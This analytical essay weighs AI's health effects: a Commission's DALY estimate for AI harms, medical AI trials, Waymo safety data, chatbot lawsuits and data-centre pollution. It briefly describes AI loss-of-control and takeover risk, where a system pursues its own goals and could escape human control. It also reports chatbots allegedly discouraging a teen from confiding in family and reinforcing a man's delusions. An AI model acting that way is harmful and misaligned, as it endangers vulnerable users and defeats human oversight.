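Press reports disagree about how AI compares with obesity. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* says malicious AI and obesity impose about the same burden. This is wrong on the Commission's figures. Dockrill, Portfolio and the Spanish health site Infosalus' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) all give 23.1 billion for obesity, which is 2.2 times the figure for AI. The uncertainty ranges in beppegrillo.it's *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, 19.5 to 26.9 billion for obesity and zero to 15.6 billion for AI, don't overlap. That site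 is an Italian politician's blog, so the ranges deserve some caution, although its central figures match the other reports.

### Nuclear war, climate change and aid

The nuclear estimate of 9.35 billion DALYs comes with an estimate of 133 million deaths. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* notes that the figure accounts for both impact and probability, so it is not the number of people the Commission expects a nuclear war to kill if one occurs. A war that killed 5 billion people would produce 133 million expected deaths if its probability were about 2.7%.

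Most of the harm would come from famine, because soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has no nuclear weapons, would have 42.4 million of the 133 million deaths, more than any other region, because its population is young and its food supply is fragile.

The close-call analysis points to a much larger danger than the Commission's estimate. If its lowest hazard, 0.1% a year, applied to a war that killed 5 billion people, the expected toll over 75 years would be about 360 million. The estimates may differ partly because the Commission counts only deaths that policy could prevent, and because the hazard applies to high-alert postures. But a gap this large is also to be expected when two methods estimate something that has never happened.

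The 1.89 billion DALYs for climate change are the difference in health burden between 4.4°C and 1.8°C of warming. They come mainly from heat and illnesses caused by fine particles in the air. Malaria would decline in parts of West and Central Africa that became too hot for it. The Commission left out mass migration, rising seas, drought and wars between states because it lacked reliable models or clear evidence. It says the true burden could be much greater, and that after 2100 climate change could become an extinction threat in its own right.

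The figure for aid refers to cuts that are already under way. The United States changed its aid policy in 2025, the United Kingdom cut its development aid to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence, and France and Germany made similar cuts. Indebted governments can't replace the money, so vaccination, malaria and HIV programmes stop. About 70% of the avoidable burden falls on sub-Saharan Africa, according to Infosalus.

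### Where the AI estimate comes from

The label "malicious AI" is misleading, because one of the three kinds of danger the Commission considered needs no malice. AI could help people design and make biological weapons. It could also damage essential systems, for example through cyberattacks on hospitals and banks, false information in medical guidelines, or autonomous weapons. The third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and disempowers or kills people.

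Policy can do more about some of these dangers than others. Governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and can set standards for cybersecurity. But according to Portfolio, the Commission says that conventional policy can do little about loss of control. Loss of control therefore fits badly with the rule that policy must be able to make a real difference to a threat. AI also fits badly with the rule that there must be enough data to model a threat, because there has never been a global AI disaster.

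The Commission filled this gap with probabilities from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.4% chance that it would cause extinction, while AI specialists gave 12% and 3%.

The Commission's October 2026 report therefore relies on opinions from before the release of ChatGPT, so its number can't reflect any later change in what experts believe. AI has since advanced enormously, which makes it more likely that advanced AI will arrive well before 2100, though not necessarily that it will be dangerous when it does. Some people close to the technology are now far more worried than the specialists were in 2022. Anderson points out that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone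 within a decade at more than 10%. One person's view can't replace a survey, and some experts think the risk is negligible.

A simple product of probability, population and remaining years gives a rough check on the 10.4 billion. This is not the Commission's method. It assumes 8.3 billion people with 40 years left on average, and that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of them:

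- With the superforecasters' probabilities, extinction contributes 0.4% of 8.3 billion deaths and lesser catastrophes contribute 1.7% of 830 million. The total is about 47 million expected deaths, or 1.9 billion life-years.
- With the specialists' probabilities, the two parts are 3% of 8.3 billion and 9% of 830 million. The total is about 324 million expected deaths, or 12.9 billion life-years.

These totals rise to 2.8 billion and 19.4 billion if we assume 60 remaining years of life, as a DALY table would. The Commission's estimate lies between the two groups' totals under either assumption. Its nuclear figures work out to about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, 10.4 billion DALYs would be about 148 million expected deaths, or 1.8% of humanity.

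AI's rank in the table therefore depends heavily on whose probabilities one accepts. At 40 years per death, the superforecasters' probabilities would put AI level with climate change, near the bottom, while the specialists' probabilities would put it just behind income inequality. Obesity's rank could not shift this much, because researchers have decades of data on how body weight affects health.

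### Measured and elicited burdens in one table

A common unit does help governments divide money and attention between threats that have little in common. Without one, the most frightening threats tend to get the most of both. The comparison shows that slow, familiar problems could cause a greater loss of healthy life this century than an unlikely catastrophe. Obesity ranks first in 154 of the 204 countries and territories. The comparison also shows that AI belongs in the same range as mental illness and war, which few health ministries would have guessed in 2022.

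But the rows of the table measure different things. The climate figure includes only the harms that researchers could model, and leaves out several of the worst. The AI forecasters could include any route to disaster they thought possible. If the Commission had asked the same people for the chance of a climate catastrophe, or had limited the AI estimate to harms with good data, the gap between 10.4 billion and 1.89 billion might be very different.

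The harm from obesity is also more predictable than the harm from AI. If the next 75 years could run a hundred times, obesity would cause many billions of DALYs every time. On the superforecasters' probabilities, AI would cause an immense catastrophe in about two of the runs and none in the rest. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who gives extra weight to humanity's survival. A Lancet editorial quoted by CNN says the Commission's goal is not to rank the threats. That is sensible given how the numbers were produced, but a table of DALYs encourages readers to rank them.

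The nuclear row also isn't a reliable baseline for a world without advanced AI, because the Commission lists the use of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a nuclear war could start. The Commission also counts nuclear weapons systems among the dangers of AI, so some of the same risk may appear in both the nuclear and AI rows. An estimate of AI's added risk would have to separate AI's effect on nuclear war from the risk that would exist without AI. It would have to do the same for pandemics, which AI could make more likely through biological weapons or less deadly through faster vaccine development.

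The Commission calls AI's potential to improve health "enormous", but its figure of 10.4 billion DALYs for AI covers only harm. That is 4.2% of the 246 billion DALYs in the reference scenario, so on a pure count of DALYs, AI medicine would make up for the harm if it reduced illness and early death by 4.2% over the same 75 years. The real break-even point could be higher, because the figure leaves out any expected harm that policy can't prevent, and loss of control may account for much of that harm.

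## Trials of AI in medicine, mental health and farming

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether an AI system improves health. Researchers use chance to decide which patients, doctors or hospitals get the system and which don't, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If one group then does better, the cause is probably either the AI or luck.

Most trials of medical AI measure an intermediate outcome, such as whether a doctor spots a tumour, rather than whether patients live longer. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reported that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by April 2024 had reducing deaths as its main goal. At least two randomised trials have since reported fewer deaths, both among hospital patients.

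### Hospital alerts and deaths

The trial that prompted Topol's article tested an AI system at two hospitals in Taiwan. The system read patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerted the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covers 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 30%.

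The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care. This would be expected if the alerts worked, since doctors got warnings only about those patients. But cardiac deaths in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a suspiciously large drop for a warning message, and the researchers couldn't fully explain how the alerts lowered mortality. Several of them also stood to gain financially from the system, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review of trials in heart medicine.

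The other trial tested CONCERN, which estimates a patient's risk from how often and when nurses make extra checks. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to record more observations, even before blood pressure or lab results change. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes how 74 units in four American hospitals were randomly assigned to show or not show the risk score. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death was 36% lower on units with the score, and stays were shorter. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

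That 36% fall covers only deaths that were the first bad event of a hospital stay, of which there were 181 with the score and 265 without. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. Going by the adjusted ratios, the score led to roughly 100 fewer first-event deaths and 100 more unexpected transfers, and some of the extra transferred patients presumably died. Cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell slightly, which would have saved some lives that the figure also doesn't include. The analysis also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. If the scores prompted doctors and families to agree such orders earlier, some deaths would have been left out of the AI group's count.

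The evidence that AI alerts can prevent deaths in hospital is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Studies without randomisation report similar or larger effects and are easier to misread. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a 35% lower risk of death in hospital, but it compares patients whose doctors acted on an alert within 24 hours with patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors may have had good reasons not to act on some alerts, including that the patient was beyond help. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets out a randomised trial of this kind of alert, with deaths as a secondary outcome. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that mortality among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell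 from 23.1% to 18.6%. It seems to compare two periods, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems that doctors used on real wards and in clinics. The systems consistently improved the process of care, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of them, the Taiwanese trial, was randomised. The review doesn't include CONCERN, another randomised trial that reported fewer deaths.

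### Fewer strokes, but no clear fall in deaths

A trial can also show less illness without showing fewer deaths. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) covers 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. At 38 of the hospitals, doctors used a system that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of vascular causes, compared with 3.9% at the other 39 hospitals. After a year the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%.

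There was no significant difference in disability or in deaths from all causes. Many second strokes and heart attacks aren't fatal, so a trial can be large enough to detect a fall in their number but too small to detect a fall in deaths. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI, because the system combined AI scan analysis with treatment recommendations based on existing evidence, and the doctors received training in using it. The share of recommended care that patients received rose from 89.8% to 91.4%, which seems a small change to produce a 26% fall in vascular events. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, notes that the trial randomised hospitals rather than individual patients, and that differences in later outpatient care might have affected the results.

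### The AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The hospitals in these trials had specialists and intensive care. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and often no senior colleague to ask. AI advice could matter more there. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, cites research that found that 60% of the deaths health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system.

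Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to build an assistant called AI Consult. It checks the notes as the clinical officer types them and flags possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. The assistant reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. These are errors in clinical decisions, which only partly determine whether a patient recovers.

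Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly between clinics. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

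The assistant did improve the work itself. Experts who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. There are several plausible reasons why this didn't lead to clearly better health:

- Treatment didn't fail for about 98% of patients even without AI, which left little room for improvement.
- Officers often disregarded the advice. Reviewers looked at 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5%.
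- Penda already ran regular audits and peer review, so its standards were probably higher than those of many public clinics.
- Two weeks is too short to see the benefit of, say, treating high blood pressure. The trial found no improvement in diagnosing or treating that condition anyway.

Only six patients died in the trial. The researchers cite a calculation that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. Proving that AI saves lives may therefore be hardest in primary care, which may also be where it could help the most people. But the language model cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, so even a small health benefit could be worth the price.

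### More cancers found and more cases diagnosed

In breast screening, more steps separate a better decision from a longer life. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the suspicious ones. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

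Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more isn't always good. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). These are often cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

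ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates work out to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than two readers, and it passed. That is a useful result for countries short of radiologists. MASAI has not shown fewer deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up.

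Diagnostic tests on past or simulated cases are further still from survival. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives these results:

| Cases | AI correct | Generalist doctors correct |
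|---|---|---|
| 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors could look things up but worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams would usually handle such hard cases in practice. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model, since OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right.

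An earlier study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The two studies are strong evidence that AI can now diagnose many written-up cases better than a generalist. They don't show how many patients would have lived longer with a more accurate diagnosis. Some diseases have no good treatment, and sometimes two possible diagnoses lead to the same treatment.

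A good AI doesn't automatically make doctors better, either. In one trial in Taj and colleagues' review, 50 doctors worked through cases with or without an earlier language model, and the model didn't improve their reasoning. Much of the AI's advantage disappears if doctors overrule correct advice, as they often did in Kenya.

### Drugs, chatbots and weather forecasts

AI could also help by finding new treatments. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, in a 12-week randomised trial of 71 patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. On the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Only 18 patients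 were on that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Lung capacity is an intermediate outcome, although a relevant one for this disease. A trial like this can show that the drug works, but not how much longer researchers would have taken to find one as good without AI.

For depression, patients' own symptoms are the outcome that matters, so trials can measure the benefit more directly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. On a 27-point scale, depression scores fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. The 3.5-point difference is large for a cheap treatment. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make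 the treatment look more effective, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist. The chatbot was also built for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations for safety.

Results for general-purpose chatbots are less encouraging. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The people who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Both trials were far too small to detect an effect on suicide. The evidence on that comes from records of individual deaths.

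The most relevant farming trial tested a forecast made without modern AI (*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, 2024). Burlig, Jina and colleagues offered farmers in some of 250 Indian villages a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. So poor farmers act on forecasts they trust, and AI should help to the extent that it makes such forecasts more accurate or cheaper. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, but this was a rollout rather than a trial, and the number of messages sent doesn't measure the effect on income.

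### From a trial result to deaths avoided

The Taiwanese trial is the best starting point for an estimate of lives saved, because its main outcome was death from any cause. Suppose 100 million patients a year are similar to those in the trial. That number and the last three percentages in the table are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die within 90 days under usual care | 4.3% of 100 million | 4,300,000 |
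| Deaths prevented if every hospital got the trial's result | 0.7 percentage points | 700,000 |
| Hospitals that adopt the alerts | 30% | 210,000 |
| Effect in ordinary use, compared with the trial | 50% | 105,000 |
| Deaths that other improvements wouldn't have prevented anyway | 50% | 52,500 |

The first step removes the most, because even in a trial that worked, about five in six of the patients who would have died still did. Accounting for adoption then cuts the number of deaths prevented by more than two-thirds. The effect might be smaller in ordinary use than in the trial, because doctors ignore alerts or there is no intensive care bed for a flagged patient. The last step, subtracting the baseline, might remove everything that is left, since an ECG alert from 2024 is far from advanced AI and hospitals could keep adopting it even if nobody built anything more capable.

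The final figure is 7.5% of the 700,000, and less than 0.1% of the world's 62 million yearly deaths. It is also very uncertain, ranging from about 3,000 to 97,000 across the trial's confidence interval with the invented numbers held fixed. The trial followed patients for only 90 days, so some of these deaths may have been postponed by months rather than years.

Even with full adoption, the full effect and no competing improvements, the estimate rises only to 700,000 deaths prevented, or just over 1% of all deaths. A large fall in world mortality would need many such tools for different diseases, or treatments that prevent most of the deaths they target. Estimating the deaths prevented from a diagnostic study like Microsoft's would take even more steps, starting with the share of patients who die because of a wrong diagnosis.

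### What trials cannot measure

Trials can only test existing systems, and they usually test old ones. Penda's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was well behind the best models by the time the results came out in 2026. The MASAI trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022. Later systems could therefore do better than a disappointing trial suggests. But even after a successful trial, better models may not bring larger benefits, because they don't add hospital beds or make doctors follow their advice. There are only forecasts for the effect of AI that speeds up medical research as a whole.

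Trials also miss effects that spread across a society, because these reach both the treatment and control groups. If a few villages get a good forecast and grow more rice, the price of rice hardly changes, but if every village does, the price may fall, which helps people who buy food and reduces the farmers' gain. Similarly, a trial of a medical chatbot can't show what happens to health if AI also puts many patients in both groups out of work.

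A trial with too few patients can miss rare harms. When something happens to none of n people, its true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Reviewers in the Penda trial attributed no serious harm to the AI among the 4,693 patients in its group, so the true risk could be as high as about one in 1,560. If a tool with that risk advised on a billion visits a year, it would seriously harm about 640,000 people.

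Enrolling more patients in trials would not help researchers estimate the risk of a catastrophe that affects everyone at once. A thousand trials in which medical software caused no harm would provide almost no information about whether someone will use a more capable system to design a virus, or whether such a system will escape human control. Any control group would face the same danger, and researchers could not repeat the experiment if it went wrong.

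## Deaths caused and prevented by AI already in use

A system that millions of people use can reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial. But nobody assigns the users at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same people without it. They can do this fairly well for driverless cars, because governments have recorded human crashes for decades, but there are no comparable records for chatbots and weapons.

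### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the most detailed safety data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published figures imply roughly these counts:

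| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The company's researchers build the human comparison from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of these are not reported to police.

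The last adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The researchers make no such adjustment for serious injuries.

The average driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study that partly corrects for this by comparing Waymo's cars with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, they had 90% fewer injury claims than those vehicles. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

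The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study that supports the main finding. The institute's researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

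Other people's mistakes seem to have caused most of Waymo's recent serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own errors, such as stopping in a bad place, mostly came from excessive caution.

The crash statistics can miss some of the harm from that kind of error. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison counts only crashes in which its vehicle makes contact. This rule is fair in one sense, since police data don't count untouched human-driven cars either. But the comparison would understate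 the harm from driverless cars if they caused more of these crashes than human drivers do.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. This is only a rough benchmark, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

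Driverless Waymos had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that in the first, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, killing a passenger in one of the other cars. In the second, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. In the third, in Dallas in August, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into the side of a Waymo.

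Two of these collisions happened within the 271.3 million miles, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 for the expected number. Compared with the benchmark of three, Waymo's true rate could therefore be anywhere from 92% lower to 2.4 times as high. Excluding crashes that weren't Waymo's fault would reduce its count to zero, but that comparison would be unfair because the human rate includes drivers who weren't at fault.

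Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation found in *Driving to Safety* that proving a low death rate by test driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Their best-known figure, given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/n rule for rare harms in medical trials, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

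Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so at the current pace it would reach a billion miles in about three and a half years. Human drivers would have about 11 deaths over that distance at the national rate, so four or fewer for Waymo would be good evidence that its rate is lower. The fall in serious injuries already makes a fall in deaths likely. But only about three deaths would have been expected over the miles Waymo has driven so far, so it has probably prevented no more than a handful.

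Waymo's results may not apply to other companies. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the others because they don't publish their driverless mileage. In China, Apollo Go's cars have driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the government releases no crash data, according to Understanding AI.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused a death. In October 2026 a Tesla in self-driving mode, with a driver in the seat, killed a man who had walked onto a Californian freeway at night. Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that the car braked and swerved before hitting him, and that a second vehicle then appears to have hit him too. An attentive human driver might also have killed him. Other mistakes involve both a person and a machine. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing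 school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin and checked with a remote worker whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past without hitting anyone.

### Chatbots, suicide and delusion

Several families have sued chatbot companies over a relative's suicide. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over his death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother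 and himself, and relatives allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him.

The conversation logs in some of these cases are disturbing, and they can show that a chatbot responded badly to someone in danger, but not whether that person would have lived without it. Lawsuits are also a poor sample. Families sue only if they find the logs and suspect the chatbot, and court records leave out people who decided against suicide after talking to a chatbot.

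In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures include people in distress whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Someone who is already suicidal or becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because it is always available.

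A few lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate among its users. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. The real baseline is uncertain because users differ from the world's population in age, income and health.

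Assessing the risk of an AI system also requires knowing how much people use it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats reports of AI incidents as public health data. The monthly number of driverless car incidents was roughly flat and incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but neither trend was statistically significant. Chatbot companies publish no measure of use as helpful as miles driven. To calculate a death rate, researchers would need to know how much different groups of people use chatbots and how many of them later die.

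A company could get better evidence by giving a new safety feature to randomly chosen users first and comparing deaths between them and other users. But detecting a 10% change in a suicide rate of nine per 100,000 would require following about 17 million people in each group for a year. Only the largest companies have that many users, and they would need a lawful way to link accounts to death records. Existing randomised trials of chatbots had hundreds of participants.

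### Air pollution from data centres

AI also affects people who never use it, because much of the electricity that data centres use comes from burning fuel. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate how many Americans die from the resulting pollution in *Health-Informed Computing*, first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. For each region, they calculate the share of electricity that goes to data centres and attribute the same share of power plant pollution to them. They add pollution from backup diesel generators, which they assume emit 10% of what their permits allow. They then use a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution goes and how many people it kills.

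| Year | Deaths from power plants | Deaths from backup generators | Total (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 401 | 32 | 433 (320–546) |
| 2028, low growth | 650 | 54 | 705 (529–880) |
| 2028, high growth | 1,165 | 97 | 1,262 (947–1,576) |

Fine particles slightly raise the risk of dying for millions of people, and no doctor could identify which deaths a data centre caused. In the model, an extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air raises death rates by about 0.6% to 1.1%. The gap between those two figures accounts for most of the width of the ranges in the table. The ranges therefore leave out much of the uncertainty about emissions, which is considerable because the model's forecasts reflect regulations as of May 2018.

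The figures cover all data centres, including those that store photos or process payments, so AI is responsible for only part of the total. But the paper leaves out chip manufacturing and assumes that on-site power plants remain uncommon, which may already be out of date. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that turbines at a single site created a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines.

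The national effect is small, since 433 deaths is less than 0.5% of the roughly 94,000 American deaths in 2019 that WHO attributed to outdoor air pollution. But the health cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. In a simulation of one company's American sites, Han and colleagues found that moving computing work to places and times with less harmful electricity could cut health costs by about a quarter without raising the energy bill.

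### Warming and AI-assisted adaptation

The effect on the climate will take much longer to appear. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate. In one scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. In the other, which is closer to what advanced AI might do, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100.

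If climate policy stays weak, modest AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and transformative AI adds 0.8°C, which brings the total to 4.2°C. In the modest case, AI hardware adds 9.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100 and the larger economy adds 12.8 billion, but AI also saves about 8 billion tonnes by making other activities more efficient. In the transformative case, hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the added emissions.

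Ye and colleagues also assume that AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. From estimates for different parts of the economy, they conclude that AI could at most cut the damage from 3°C of warming from 3.12% of economic output to 1.81%, a reduction of 42%. They write the damage at temperature T as

D = [0.58 + 0.42 × (K₀/K)^0.1736] × a₁T^a₂,

where K is the amount of AI capital, K₀ is its starting level, and a₁ and a₂ describe damage without adaptation. They chose the exponent 0.1736 so that AI achieves half of the possible reduction by 2050. By this formula, AI capital would have to grow about 54-fold to get halfway and about 2,900-fold to get three-quarters of the way. The assumption that half the potential arrives by 2050 is a guess about adoption, not something anyone has measured.

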